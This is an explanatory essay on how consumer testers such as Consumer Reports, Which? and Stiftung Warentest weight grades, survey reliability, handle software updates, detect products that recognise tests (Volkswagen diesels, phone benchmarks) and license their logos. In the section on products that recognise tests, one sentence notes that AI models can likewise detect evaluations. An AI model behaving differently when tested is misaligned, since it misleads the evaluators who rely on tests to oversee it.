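These results are close to a worst case. For each test, Rohn and Weihe reported the variation that moved the products furthest on average, and most of the million variations would have moved them less. They also searched separately for weights that would change a product's verbal grade, and found only three such products among the 161 in the ten Stiftung Warentest tests. One was a multivitamin juice, the only product in its test graded "very good", which would have dropped to "good".

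So the verbal grades seem fairly robust to small changes in weights, but the exact order of products seems much less robust. Readers would do well to treat products a tenth of a grade apart as equals. But reasonable people can disagree about weights by far more than two points. A commuter may want noise cancelling to count for 30% of the score, while someone who listens at home may not want it to count at all. Rohn and Weihe's experiment does not measure how much the grades would change for these two readers.

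Weights can decide which product wins, so a tester that chose them after seeing the results could favour one product, perhaps without meaning to. BDI advises the industry experts on Stiftung Warentest's boards to check beforehand that the weights match experience in the market. Stiftung Warentest lists weighting and grading after the laboratory's report, but this may only mean that staff apply previously fixed weights at that stage. A tester could remove the doubt by publishing the weights and knockout rules before the laboratory starts work.

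### One grade or several?

Rohn and Weihe suggest that testers could publish the partial grades and leave readers to combine them. Readers could then no longer mistake a small difference in the total for a real difference in quality, and each could decide what matters, such as noise cancelling for a commuter or sound for a home listener. Manufacturers would also find it harder to advertise a narrow victory that other weights would have reversed.

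Consumer Reports defends its single score by arguing that a car buyer who is short of time may struggle with the results of more than 50 tests. Other products present the same difficulty. A table of 20 products with six partial grades each contains 120 numbers, and a reader in a hurry may look only at the first row or pick a familiar brand. This reader also weights the properties, but less carefully than an expert board would.

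Without an overall grade, readers would also have to apply their own knockout rules. Most people can decide whether they care more about sound or battery life, but few can judge whether the amount of a flame retardant in an ear cushion should rule out a pair of headphones. The tester can judge that much better.

Publishing the overall grade, the partial grades and the weights answers most of these objections. Readers in a hurry can use the overall grade, and readers with unusual needs can weight the partial grades differently. Stiftung Warentest's printed tables make this possible, although readers also need the exact deduction rules to reproduce every grade. Consumer Reports' readers can see how a car did on the road and in the reliability survey, but without the weights they can't work out how much a poor reliability rating lowered its overall grade.

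## What can surveys of subscribers show about reliability?

The poor reliability rating that lowered Mercedes-Benz in Consumer Reports' car ranking came from surveys of car owners, not from track tests. Every year the organisation asks its members what has gone wrong with their cars and uses the answers to predict how reliable new ones will be.

### Why a laboratory can't measure breakdowns

Laboratories can test durability well when a product does one simple job, as a beard trimmer does. A car has thousands of parts that wear out, rust or fail in different ways, and no machine can speed up all of these processes at once. If a tester instead drove each car for five years, it would publish the results long after dealers had stopped selling that model.

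A tester would also need far more cars than it can afford. Consumer Reports tests about 50 new cars a year, according to Zino (2025), in *Japanese Top Consumer Reports 2026 Automotive Report*. Suppose it kept one car from each of two models for three years, and that 10% of cars of the first model and 20% of the second develop a serious fault in that time. The chance that both cars or neither would develop a fault is 74%, and the tester would then learn nothing about which model is better. The chance that only the worse model would develop one is 18%, and the chance that only the better model would is 8%. So if only one car developed a fault, it would be the better model nearly a third of the time.

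### From owners' answers to a prediction

Members report the serious problems that their cars have had in the past 12 months. The Car Guide's *Top 10 Most Reliable 2026 Models According to Consumer Reports* lists some of the survey's 20 trouble areas, including the engine, transmission, electric-car battery, charging, and paint and trim. Consumer Reports gives severe problems more weight than minor ones and turns the result into a score out of 100.

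To predict the reliability of a new car whose design has hardly changed, Consumer Reports generally averages the scores of the latest three model years. If they scored 58, 62 and 66, the prediction is 62. A redesigned model has no such record, so the organisation relies on the brand's history and on similar models that share its parts.

According to Consumer Reports' *Hybrids Are Still the Most Reliable Cars, CR Survey Shows*, the 2025 survey covered about 380,000 vehicles, from the 2000 model year to a few early 2026 models. If 250 models were on sale each year and members owned equal numbers of each, that would be fewer than 60 cars per model and year. In practice, the survey covers many more of the popular recent models and almost none of the rare ones. Consumer Reports has traditionally wanted about 100 cars or more of a model from one year before scoring it. To rank a brand in 2025,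 it needed data on at least two models from at least two recent model years, according to its *Who Makes the Most Reliable New Cars*.

### The results of December 2026

The newest survey, published on 3 December 2026, covered about 320,000 vehicles. Honda topped the rankings for the first time since they began in 2002, according to AutoSpies' *Tesla Hits Its Best Consumer Reports Ranking Ever* (2026), a summary on a car-news site. Buick, Ford and Tesla were all in the top ten, the first time three American brands had done so.

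In the 2024 to 2026 model years, electric cars had about 86% more problems than cars that run only on petrol, plug-in hybrids had 112% more, and ordinary hybrids, which drivers don't plug in, had 9% fewer. A plug-in hybrid combines an engine with a large battery and charging equipment, so it has more parts that can fail. But ordinary hybrids also have two power systems, so complexity alone can't explain the difference. Ordinary hybrids may be more reliable partly because manufacturers have had longer to fix their faults.

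*2027年最可靠汽車品牌排行榜出爐* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese-language newspaper report, lists the scores of all 26 brands. Honda had 64, Toyota 63, and Lexus and Acura 61 each. Ram, a maker of pickup trucks, came last with 17. The top nine brands were within five points of one another, while the bottom nine were spread over 30 points.

### When is a difference real?

A survey of some owners gives only an estimate for all owners. Suppose 100 owners of each of two models answer, and 12% of the first group and 18% of the second report trouble. The second model looks half as likely again to go wrong. To see whether chance could explain this, assume that both models have the same true rate, 15%. The standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary from one survey to the next, is then

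√(0.15 × 0.85 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

The observed difference of 6 points is about 1.2 standard errors, below the 1.96 that statisticians usually require before they call a difference clear. If the two models were equally reliable, nearly a quarter of such surveys would still show a difference of 6 points or more. The data are consistent with the first model being anywhere from 16 points better to 4 points worse. With about 270 owners of each model, the same percentages would just reach the usual threshold. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size, a tester would need about 550 owners of each model.

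Rankings make the problem worse because readers focus on the best and worst models. If 20 models all had a true trouble rate of 15% and 100 owners of each answered the survey, chance alone would typically give the top-ranked model a reported rate of about 8% and the bottom-ranked model about 22%.

The order at the top of the brand ranking therefore deserves little attention. Subaru led in 2024, Toyota narrowly overtook it in 2025 and Honda led by one point in 2026. Brand scores combine several models and are steadier than the score of one model, but a one-point lead is still almost no use to a buyer. Chance is very unlikely, however, to produce a gap as large as the 47 points between Honda and Ram.

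### Are subscribers typical owners?

Kelley Blue Book, a car valuation company, objects that Consumer Reports surveys its own readers, which creates "a sort of reinforcement spiral" for brands they like. Readers buy what the magazine recommends, so it gets many responses about some brands and few about others. Dodge, Infiniti and Porsche were missing from the 2025 ranking because too few members had bought one. A brand with poor ratings may struggle to show that it has improved, because readers avoid its cars and the survey then covers too few of them to score.

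The spiral affects which cars the survey covers, but it does not necessarily distort their scores. If members service their cars more carefully than other people do, every brand will have fewer breakdowns in the survey than on the road, and the order may stay the same. The order changes only if the difference between members and other owners is larger for some brands than for others. Perhaps Ram owners tow heavier loads, though Ford also sells many pickups and scored 59.

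Few Consumer Reports members take part in its surveys. The 2025 survey covered 380,000 vehicles, or one for every 12 of its roughly 4.6 million members, and some members presumably reported on more than one car. Owners with a grievance may be more likely to answer. If 12% of owners with trouble responded but only 8% of those without, a model with a true trouble rate of 12% would show a rate of 17% in the survey, and one with a true rate of 18% would show 25%. Both survey rates are too high, but the more reliable model still has the lower one.

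A larger sample would reduce the effect of chance but would not correct this error. According to AutoInformed, Jake Fisher, who runs Consumer Reports' car testing, told the Automotive Press Association that the 2025 survey covered more vehicles than any in a very long time, and that Consumer Reports had made it easier to complete. An easier form may help with both problems, because it can bring in owners who have little to complain about. However, the number of vehicles fell by about a sixth the next year.

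Trusting the ratings may also change how members describe their cars. Someone who bought a Toyota for its reputation might dismiss a rattle that would annoy the owner of another brand, and owners decide for themselves which problems are serious. Asking about specific parts reduces this risk, since owners are unlikely to disagree about whether a gearbox was replaced. Rivian owners provide some evidence against a strong effect, because they were very satisfied but still reported many faults in 2025. The brand ranked 23rd of 26 for reliability in 2026. Comparing cars that differ mainly in their badge, such as the Toyota GR86 and the Subaru BRZ, would be a better test. If owners of one reported far more engine trouble, the cause would more likely be their expectations than the engine.

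Surveys of other people can also show whether Consumer Reports' members are unusual. J.D. Power, a market research company, surveys car owners whether or not they read Consumer Reports. *Do Plug-In Hybrids Have A Reliability Problem?* (Rawlins-Wilson, 2026) points out that both organisations find plug-in hybrids less reliable overall, although some models do well. In Britain, Which? found that plug-in hybrids had the highest repair bills and ordinary hybrids the lowest. The habits of American subscribers are unlikely to have produced all three results.

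### Redesigned models

Predictions from past years are weakest when the manufacturer has just redesigned the car. Fisher said in December 2025 that gradual redesigns improve reliability, while aggressive changes and new technology often lead to setbacks (Consumer Reports, 2025). AutoSpies' *Consumer Reports Ranks Subaru As Best Brand* (2026) reprints a passage in which the organisation repeated the point a year later. Redesigned models tend to have more problems in their first year but can improve later, as those of the Korean brand Genesis did.

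This advice is useful for redesigned cars in general, but it can be wrong about a particular one. Toyota's redesigned 4Runner, for example, made a solid start in the 2025 survey and helped the brand into first place. When a car has no record of its own, its predicted score mostly reflects its manufacturer. Buyers who can wait a year will have the first owners' reports.

### Frozen screens and failed engines

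A survey that only counts problems gives a frozen screen the same weight as a failed engine. J.D. Power reports the number of problems per 100 vehicles. In its 2026 study of three-year-old cars, the average was 204, the highest since the study took its current form, and infotainment (the screen, phone connection and audio system) caused more problems than anything else. SlashGear's *Consumer Reports Stopped Recommending 18 Cars For 2026* takes the figure as a sign that cars in general are becoming less reliable. It could equally mean that cars have more software problems while their engines last as long as before.

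Severity weights deal with this, but they can also reverse the ranking. If 100 cars of one model have 30 screen faults and two engine failures, and 100 of another have ten screen faults and six engine failures, the first model has twice as many problems, 32 against 16. But if an engine failure counts ten times as much as a screen fault, the first model gets 50 penalty points and the second gets 70, so the first ranks as more reliable.

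Which? found a reversal of this kind among real cars in 2026, according to Nedelea's *Used EVs Were More Likely To Have Problems*. It surveyed 1,228 owners of electric cars and 12,710 owners of petrol cars, and all the cars were five to nine years old. Electric-car owners were more likely to report at least one fault (41% against 38%) but less likely to report a major one (15% against 18%), meaning a fault that affected how the car drove, forced it to limp home or to a garage, or took it off the road. With samples this large, these three-point differences are about 2.1 and 2.6 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation for either. Average repair bills were almost the same, at £584 for electric cars and £563 for petrol cars.

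Buyers can't tell from a reliability score, even one weighted for severity, how much a car will cost to maintain and repair. BMW ranked seventh for reliability in 2026 with a score of 59, but members reported spending $11,465 on maintenance and repairs over a BMW's first ten years. Tesla scored 56, and its cars cost $5,655 over the same period, the least of any brand.

### What inspectors find

Germany requires cars to pass regular roadworthiness inspections, so the results don't depend on which owners choose to answer a survey. TÜV, a group of German inspection companies, analysed 9.7 million inspections from July 2025 to June 2026. Nedelea reports in *Nearly 1 In 5 Tesla Model Ys Failed Their First German Inspection* that Tesla's Model Y came last of 109 models at the first inspection, at around three years old. Inspectors found major defects in 18.5% of Model Ys, against an average of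 6.4%, and worn suspension joints 24 times as often as on comparable cars. By contrast, Consumer Reports gave the Model Y 54, an average score, based on its members' survey answers.

Mileage accounts for some of this. The inspected Model Ys had covered an average of 58,000 kilometres, compared with 47,000 for the whole group, according to 凤凰网's *德国TV年度车辆检测报告出炉 特斯拉Model Y连续两年可靠性垫底* (2026), a Chinese report on the inspections. If defects rose in proportion to distance, the extra driving would raise the average of 6.4% only to about 8%. The report also cites the motoring club ADAC, which notes that Tesla sets no service intervals. Owners of other cars may have a worn brake disc replaced at a routine service before the inspection.

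The remaining difference probably comes from what each method can detect. A driver may not notice a loose suspension joint, and so won't report it. An inspector doesn't ask whether the car failed to charge last winter, and won't see a breakdown that a garage has already repaired. A buyer of a used Model Y should therefore have the suspension checked, even if the owner reports no problems.

### Microsoft's Surface computers

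In August 2017 Consumer Reports stopped recommending four versions of Microsoft's Surface Laptop and Surface Book, although they had done well in the laboratory. Members had reported on about 90,000 laptops and tablets of various brands, and from their answers Consumer Reports estimated that 25% of Microsoft's devices would have problems by the end of the second year of ownership. Members complained of freezes, sudden shutdowns and touchscreens that did not respond properly. Besides laboratory tests and surveys, there is a third kind of evidence, which is manufacturers' own records of returns and repairs.

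Microsoft objected that its failure and return rates for the Surface Pro 4 and Surface Book were well below 25%, but it didn't publish figures that outsiders could check. Both sides may have been right. Someone who restarts a frozen computer every week has a problem to report in a survey but may never return the machine. If a quarter of owners have trouble and a quarter of those return the device, the return rate is about 6%. The survey's question is more useful to a buyer who wants a computer that works.

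Microsoft had a stronger argument about the Surface Laptop, which had been on sale for only about two months. No owner could yet know how it would behave in its second year, so Consumer Reports based its prediction on older Microsoft devices. Consumer Reports recommended several Surface models again in 2018, after newer survey results put Microsoft roughly level with most other brands. Some readers who avoided the Surface Laptop in 2017 may have been put off by faults in computers that Microsoft had already replaced.

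## How can a product be rated if its software changes after purchase?

A manufacturer can change a product that customers already own by updating its software. A laboratory tests the unit it bought, running the software available at the time. By the time a reader buys the same model, an update may have made it better or worse, or the manufacturer may have shut down the servers it depends on. Consumer Reports noted that Humane's $699 wearable AI pin became electronic waste after such a shutdown early in 2025, little more than a year after it went on sale.

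### Nineteen feet in nine days

On 21 May 2018 Consumer Reports declined to recommend the Tesla Model 3, an electric car. In its tests, the car needed 152 feet (46 metres) to stop from 60 miles per hour, about 7 feet more than a Ford F-150 pickup truck. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied the next day that the cause might be "firmware tuning" and that an over-the-air update, which a car receives through its internet connection without a visit to a garage, could solve it (Fortune, 2018).

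Tesla sent the update, which changed the antilock brake software, about a week after the test results came out. In a retest the car stopped in 133 feet, which was 19 feet shorter than before and typical for its class. By 30 May Consumer Reports was recommending the car. If both cars brake evenly, the one with the old software is still moving at about 21 miles per hour at the point where the updated one has stopped. Jake Fisher had tested more than 1,000 cars in 19 years at Consumer Reports and had never before seen an update improve a car's performance on the track.

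Each verdict was correct for the software installed at the time. But the update also changed the touch-screen controls for the mirrors and steering wheel, which the testers had found hard to use while driving. The testers discovered this change themselves, and would have missed it if they had retested only the brakes.

They had also criticised the wind noise, the stiff ride and the rear seat. Musk said that Tesla had already addressed these problems on the production line, but those changes did not affect the car that Consumer Reports already owned. The organisation rented a newer one from Tesla to examine, but it does not use rented cars in its formal tests. It would have had to buy a second Model 3 to change its grades for noise, ride and the rear seat.

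### A laptop that lasted 16 hours, then less than four

In December 2016 Consumer Reports refused to recommend Apple's new MacBook Pro laptops after testing ones it had bought in a shop. In three consecutive tests of one 13-inch model, the battery lasted 16 hours, then 12.75, then 3.75 (Fortune, 2016). The average is 10.8 hours, slightly better than the 10 hours Apple advertised, so a tester that looked only at averages would have found nothing wrong.

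Apple traced the problem to a bug in Safari, its web browser. Consumer Reports had switched off the browser's cache, which stores copies of web pages so that the computer doesn't have to download them again. This setting triggered an intermittent fault in how Safari reloaded icons. With normal settings, the laptops consistently reached the expected battery life, according to MacRumors' *Consumer Reports Retesting MacBook Pro Battery Life* (2017).

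Apple objected that few customers would ever turn the cache off. Laptop Mag, which runs its own battery tests, defended the setting because it accurately imitated someone who visits hundreds of different pages. A test that loads the same few pages repeatedly with the cache on would mostly measure how well the computer reads its disk. Both arguments seem right, because the setting suited its purpose, but results affected by a bug that appeared only with the cache off were a poor guide to the battery life most buyers would get.

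Apple fixed the bug, and on 12 January 2017 Consumer Reports recommended all three models. The 13-inch version without a touch bar averaged 18.75 hours of battery life in the retest. MacRumors' *Consumer Reports Reverses Course, Recommends MacBook Pro Following New Testing* (2017) adds that the retest used a trial (beta) version of Apple's operating system. Although the laptops came from a shop, the result depended on software that Apple supplied before most customers had it. A tester in this position can repeat the measurement once the public version is released.

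In Laptop Mag's test, the 13-inch MacBook Pro's battery lasted 9 hours and 50 minutes, about half of Consumer Reports' figure. Buyers can use either number to compare laptops tested by the same magazine, but neither reliably predicts how long a battery will last at home.

### When to suspend a recommendation

In spring 2021 Tesla stopped fitting radar to the Model 3 and Model Y. Cars built from 27 April relied on cameras to warn of a collision and to brake if the driver did not react. After a briefing from Tesla, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety agency, stopped listing these features for the new cars. Krisher (2021) reported that Consumer Reports had withdrawn its "Top Pick" status from the new cars by 27 May. The Model 3's overall score fell from 78 to 75.

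Nobody had shown that the cameras were worse, but no independent body had tested them. In June the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, tested a Model 3 without radar and got the same results as with radar. Consumer Reports restored the award on 29 June, as it explains in *Tesla Model 3 Regains CR Top Pick Status and IIHS Safety Award*. NHTSA's website still listed the collision warning and automatic braking as unavailable that day.

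For about a month, Consumer Reports rated a good car slightly too low. If it had kept the award and the cameras had failed, some buyers would have trusted automatic brakes that did not work. That error would have been much worse, so suspending the award was reasonable. It was also cheap, because two other bodies supplied the evidence and Consumer Reports did not have to buy anything or run a crash test.

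Jalopnik quotes Fisher as saying that Consumer Reports updates its scores when a manufacturer adds or removes key features. A promise to add a feature does not affect the score. In April 2017, Consumer Reports dropped Tesla's Model S from first to third among ultra-luxury cars because those built since late October lacked the automatic emergency braking that Tesla had announced as standard. Fortune (2017) notes that Tesla had told Consumer Reports it would send the missing software that same week.

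### Doorbells, televisions and the Digital Standard

Early in 2024, while evaluating video doorbells for their routine ratings, Consumer Reports' engineers found that two models, from the brands Eken and Tuck, were nearly identical and equally insecure. Anyone who held down the button for eight seconds could connect the doorbell to their own phone and take control of it. Even after the owner regained control, the intruder could use the doorbell's serial number to fetch still images without a password. *These Video Doorbells Have Terrible Security. Amazon Sells Them Anyway* (2024) describes how an engineer obtained a picture of a colleague at her back door, 2,923 miles away. At least ten other brands sold what looked like the same device.

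Consumer Reports marked both models "Don't Buy: Safety Risk". Eken had not answered the organisation's warnings before publication, but afterwards it issued new firmware, the software built into the device. Engineers confirmed the repair in April 2024, and *Eken Fixes Security Issues in Doorbell Cameras* reports that Consumer Reports then removed the labels. All four doorbells in its laboratory had updated themselves, although one took almost two days. Consumer Reports told owners how to check the version number, since a doorbell that has been offline may still have the old firmware.

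Samsung's televisions had a less serious fault. In February 2018 Consumer Reports (2018) announced that hackers thousands of miles away could change channels or turn up the volume on millions of sets from Samsung and from brands that use the Roku system, but could not spy on viewers. Later that year Samsung updated its 2018 models, and the engineers found that their attack no longer worked. Consumer Reports said Samsung planned a similar update for its 2017 models in the autumn. In the meantime, a single security grade for Samsung televisions would have been wrong for one of the two model years.

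Testers have good reason to check a manufacturer's fix themselves. Some Asus routers sent owners' Wi-Fi passwords across the internet in plain text. Asus's first fix disguised the passwords partly with Base64, a code that anyone can reverse, and Consumer Reports engineers told the company they could still read them. By 30 September 2025 they no longer could, according to *How CR's Testing Team is Boosting Security*. Testers sometimes struggle even to report a fault. *More Smart Home Companies Want to Hear from Security Researchers* found that ten of the 75 smart-home manufacturers Consumer Reports surveyed in 2025 had no dedicated contact for security problems.

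The Samsung test was the first to use the Digital Standard, a set of criteria for privacy, security and related rights that Consumer Reports launched with several partner organisations in March 2017. The version for doorbells, which Consumer Reports attached to its technical report on the Eken model, has a criterion called "Security Over Time". For this, testers check whether the manufacturer tells buyers before purchase how long it will support the product, whether updates install automatically and whether the device verifies that they are genuine. In 2020 Consumer Reports made privacy and security part of the overall rating for televisions.

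Consumer Reports' engineers were still assessing connected devices against the standard in October 2025, though it seems to have become mainly a checklist for their own laboratory. Consumer Reports promises quarterly revisions in its description of the project, but the copyright notice on the standard's website ends in 2020.

### Which updates deserve a retest?

Maria Rerecich, who directs product testing at Consumer Reports, told an in-house interviewer that if her staff tested everything every day, they would never test any new products. Rough arithmetic supports her. Consumer Reports tested more than 1,500 connected products, apps and services in about five years, or roughly 300 a year. If each of the 1,500 received one update a month and every update required a retest, the laboratory would face 18,000 retests a year, or about 60 for every new item it tested.

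Her staff instead use tools that show when a manufacturer has changed something, and then decide whether the change matters. An update to emergency braking obviously deserves a retest, unlike a new choice of wallpaper. But manufacturers often describe an update only as "bug fixes", and an update can also change the privacy policy. Rerecich would like complete release notes so that testers can spend their time on the updates most likely to change a grade.

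Testers can also record which software they tested. Consumer Reports' technical report on the doorbells lists the firmware and phone app versions, so owners can check whether they have the software that was tested. But these version numbers don't cover software on servers. One of Eken's faults was in a server that sent out images without requiring a password. The company could repair that server, or introduce a new fault, without changing the doorbell's version number. For such products, testers also have to record the date of the test and repeat the check from time to time.

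Retests are most useful if the method stays the same. In its continuous testing, Stiftung Warentest keeps one test programme for as long as possible, which makes it easier to compare a result from autumn with one from spring. Which? revised its phone tests in 2024, and Darlow warns in *How we test mobile phones* that newer scores are not fully comparable with older ones. A phone that went from 74% to 76% across that revision might not have improved.

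### Phones that run out of updates

A phone can become a bad purchase even if nothing about it changes, because once the manufacturer stops sending security updates, criminals can exploit faults that nobody will repair. The Star (2019) reported that Stiftung Warentest compared manufacturers' updates in 2019 and found that iPhones and Google's Pixel phones received the most over several years.

In April 2021 Which? decided that a phone with less than a year of support left could not be a Best Buy. Samsung's Galaxy S8 and S9 and Huawei's P30 were among the phones that lost the label. Which? (2021) estimated that 40% of the more than 450 models in its database had less than a year of support left and that 24% probably had none. It had to estimate because manufacturers do not always publish the date when support ends.

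Which? pointed out that under the one-year rule, someone on a typical two-year contract could still be paying for a phone that no longer received updates. Which? now requires at least two years of remaining support for a Best Buy or Great Value label.

Like unreliable headphones, a phone loses the label but keeps its score, only 2% of which depends on security. Readers can still use the score to judge the hardware, which helps those who already own the phone. But a reader who sorts phones by score without looking at the labels could pick one that will soon be unsafe.

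### Products that recognise the test

A retest is of little use if the product behaves differently in the laboratory. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, some Volkswagen diesels had software that recognised the emissions test by monitoring the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. These readings could reveal a test because the car stands on rollers and follows a fixed speed schedule.

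Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by attaching portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and a Passat 5 to 20 times. Volkswagen responded in December 2014 with a recall to update the software. California's regulator then altered the laboratory test to run one phase of the official schedule repeatedly, and emissions rose as the run went on, which showed that the update had not solved the problem.

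Phone makers did something similar on a smaller scale. In 2013 the technology site AnandTech found that Samsung's Galaxy S4 ran its graphics chip at 532 megahertz in certain benchmarks, which are apps that measure speed, but at no more than 480 in games. Another site, Ars Technica, renamed a benchmark so that Samsung's Galaxy Note 3 would not recognise it. The phone had scored up to 20% higher under the original name. In 2018 the company UL compared the public version of its 3DMark benchmark with a private copy. Some Huawei phones scored up to 47% higher on the public version, and UL removed them from its rankings.

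Buying phones from retailers, as Which? does, would not have stopped Samsung's phones from recognising tests, and evaluators face the same difficulty with AI models that do this. Which?'s battery test offers better protection. A robot arm operates the phone much as an owner would, playing videos, making calls, taking photographs and using a map, so there are few signs of a test for the phone's software to detect.

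A fair comparison requires the same conditions for every product, which are harder to ensure if the tester changes the test to surprise the manufacturer. A tester can keep its standard test for the ranking and run a disguised version on some of the products as a check. If repeated runs of a benchmark normally differ by 2% or 3%, and the two versions differ by 20%, the tester should find the cause before accusing anyone of fraud. Apple's laptops also behaved differently under test conditions, but because of a bug that made them look worse.

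## May manufacturers advertise a good rating?

Consumer Reports, Which? and Stiftung Warentest all let manufacturers advertise a good rating if they buy a licence. The licence lets the tester control how companies use its name, but it also means the tester sells to the companies it grades. Another problem is that a logo can stay on a box after the result behind it is out of date.

### From a ban to "CR Recommended"

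For decades Consumer Reports barred companies from mentioning its ratings in advertising, and it sued those that did. In *Consumers Union of United States, Inc. v. Theodore Hamm Brewing Co., Inc.* (1970), a federal judge in Connecticut called the organisation's suit against a brewery "another in a long series of actions".

Consumers Union, which publishes Consumer Reports, did not always win in court. In 1983 two television commercials for Regina vacuum cleaners quoted a Consumer Reports article without permission. According to a summary by the U.S. Copyright Office, both commercials disclaimed any endorsement by the organisation. A district judge ordered them off the air for infringing its copyright, but an appeals court lifted the order. A judge who wanted the court to rehear the appeal wrote in *Consumers Union of U.S., Inc. v. General Signal Corp* (1984) that no earlier case had let a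 manufacturer use such findings in its advertising. The appeal concerned only a preliminary order, and the two sides were still in court three years later, in *Consumers Union of US, Inc. v. New Regina Corp* (1987).

Consumer Reports also relies on trademark law and on a New York statute. *Unlawful use of name or other identification of certain non-profit organizations* requires a company to get written consent before using a nonprofit product tester's name in advertising.

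Consumer Reports began to relax its policy around 2016, according to Rob Gentile, who manages its brand licensing (*Why Consumer Reports lifted its decades-long ban on mentioning ratings in ads*, Retail Brew). Companies could then license whole articles, including the comparison charts, for their websites and social media. They could not shorten or excerpt the articles, so a company that wanted to show its good grade also had to show its product's faults and its competitors' good grades.

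Readers may not have noticed the change. One reader, commenting on Mouse Print's *Consumer Reports Relaxes Its Non-Commercialization Policy*, compared the magazine's August and September 2019 issues. In August, Consumer Reports still promised not to allow its name or content "to be used for any promotional purposes". In September, it said it licensed its content and might receive fees, and the reader found no other notice of the change in that issue.

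Consumer Reports began piloting its "CR Recommended" mark in June 2020 and announced the full programme in February 2021 (Consumer Reports, 2021). A manufacturer can buy the mark only after Consumer Reports has published a recommendation. Online, the mark links to the product's overall score, "highs" and "lows". On packaging and in advertisements, a QR code leads to the same information. Consumer Reports monitors how companies use the mark and can revoke it if a product becomes unsafe or starts to perform poorly.

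For the pilot, Consumer Reports' *License the CR Recommended Mark* listed fixed six-month fees for each model. A manufacturer paid $7,500 to use the mark on its own website and unpaid social media, $10,000 to use it in online shops and another $10,000 for displays in physical shops. All three uses would have cost $55,000 a year per model. Consumer Reports has since declined to disclose what companies pay. The YGS Group, which sells the licences on its behalf, told Retail Brew that more than half of the brands had renewed every year.

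LG is a prominent customer. When Retail Brew reported on the programme, LG's online shop had a section with 29 recommended appliances. Its pages for front-loading washing machines showed a licensed Consumer Reports chart in which LG made nine of the ten highest-rated models. LG had also licensed a reliability survey in which it tied with two other brands for second place. Jose Cardona, who markets LG's home appliances, said that showing the faults was "a harder sell for leadership", but he wanted the badge as a "tiebreaker" among similar steel machines in a shop.

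The required link protects buyers only if they follow it. Mouse Print describes a Kia television commercial that named four recommended models and said in faint small print that Consumer Reports does not endorse products. Viewers could scan a QR code to learn that one of these cars was among 153 recommended SUVs, but those who didn't could easily have thought the distinction was much rarer. On the American retailer Costco's website, the summary beside an LG dishwasher was too small to read even on a 24-inch monitor.

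### Logo licences in Germany, Britain, Australia and Austria

RAL, a nonprofit body, has handled and monitored the licensing of Stiftung Warentest's logo since June 2013. Before that, the foundation charged only a €500 handling fee. Under the new system, companies paid €7,000 to advertise in print or online and €15,000 to add television or cinema, according to W&V's *Warentest-Siegel wird härter und teurer*. A spokeswoman explained that some manufacturers had put the logo on products the foundation had never tested, and others had put it on new versions of tested products.

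Many of the rules in RAL's *Allgemeine Vertragsbedingungen* (2020), its general licence terms, deal with this kind of misuse. An advertisement must include the overall grade, if there is one, and where and when the foundation published it. A company may not single out a favourable remark if others were less favourable. On screen, the result must stay visible for at least three seconds. If a company sells the tested product under another name, it must also name the model the foundation tested. But RAL doesn't check that the two are identical, and relies on the company's assurance.

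A licence normally lasts two years and ends at the latest two and a half years after the foundation first published the result. For apps and other software, these limits are one year and eighteen months. Companies can apply for a further year for some products, but not for those that regularly receive firmware updates over the internet. A licence also ends as soon as the manufacturer changes a feature that the foundation tested. Under this rule, Tesla's 2018 brake update would have ended a licence for the Model 3, even though the update made the car safer.

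If a company breaks the licence terms and ignores a one-week deadline to comply, RAL can cancel the licence and keep the fee. RAL can also cancel if new facts make further advertising irresponsible towards consumers, in which case it refunds the fee for each full quarter that remains. The refund is fair to a manufacturer that has broken no rule, but it means RAL loses money when it acts on a newly discovered danger.

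Which? sells licences for many logos, including Best Buy, Great Value, Eco Buy and Cheapest Supermarket, which goes to the supermarket with the lowest prices each month. It does not publish its licence prices, which depend on where a company wants to use the logo. Companies cannot nominate themselves for most of these logos. But local builders, car repairers and other traders apply to become Which? Trusted Traders, and they discuss fees with the sales team before an assessor examines their business. This makes the Trusted Traders scheme closer to certification than to a comparative test.

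The Australian consumer organisation CHOICE takes no advertising, but it licenses four awards to companies, including one for the best brand in a product category. Each licence lasts six or 12 months, and CHOICE negotiates the fee based on the licence's length, how the company will use it and how many products it covers.

Austria's VKI is unusual in publishing its prices. It charges €1,600 to advertise a rating in one channel, such as packaging or television, and €6,400 for all channels (VKI, 2025). Companies with a balance sheet of up to €43 million pay €1,100 for one channel and €4,400 for all. A renewal for all channels costs 80% of the current price.

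### Can a company use the result without paying?

A trademark owner can normally stop other companies from using its mark only if they use it on goods or services similar to those it registered the mark for. This is a problem for a tester, which registers its logo for magazines and consumer advice, while manufacturers want to put the logo on products such as toothpaste.

In 2005 the German magazine *ÖKO-TEST* rated Dr. Liebe's toothpaste "very good", and the company bought a licence to use the magazine's logo. In 2014 the publisher found that Dr. Liebe was still using it. By then the magazine had published a new toothpaste test with new criteria, and the product had a different name, description and packaging. In its *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber) of 11 April 2019*, the European Union's Court of Justice ruled that ordinary trademark protection did not cover this case, because toothpaste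 does not resemble consumer advice. But the owner of a well-known mark can object to its use on any product if the user, without good reason, takes unfair advantage of the mark's reputation or damages it.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the BGH, applied this ruling to three retailers in December 2019. One of them had shown the *ÖKO-TEST* logo beside a slatted bed base and a bicycle helmet on its website. The magazine had given both products good results, but it had tested the bed base in another size and design and the helmet in another colour. The retailer argued that it was only informing its customers. In *Unlautere Ausnutzung der Unterscheidungskraft oder Wertschätzung einer Marke* (2019), the court accepted that customers and retailers have an interest in such information, but gave more weight to the magazine's interest in controlling advertisements that use its name. The retailer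 was also profiting from a reputation that the magazine had paid to build.

These rulings protect the logo, not the fact that a product did well. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2020) concluded that companies can still cite a result free of charge in plain text, as long as they name the source clearly and sell the same product that the magazine tested. In December 2021 the BGH ruled that a manufacturer may not use a test logo once a newer test with changed criteria exists, according to MTR Legal's *BGH awards damages for test seal trademark infringement* (2022).

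Publishing many results at once is riskier than citing one. On 17 September 2026 the regional court in Frankfurt ruled for Stiftung Warentest against chip.de, a technology site with more than 20 million monthly users. *Stiftung Warentest gewinnt gegen chip.de* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes three articles that listed the foundation's test winners beside affiliate links. One article, on washing machines, had more than 40 links to offers. Another published for free the individual shower-head grades that the foundation charges readers to see.

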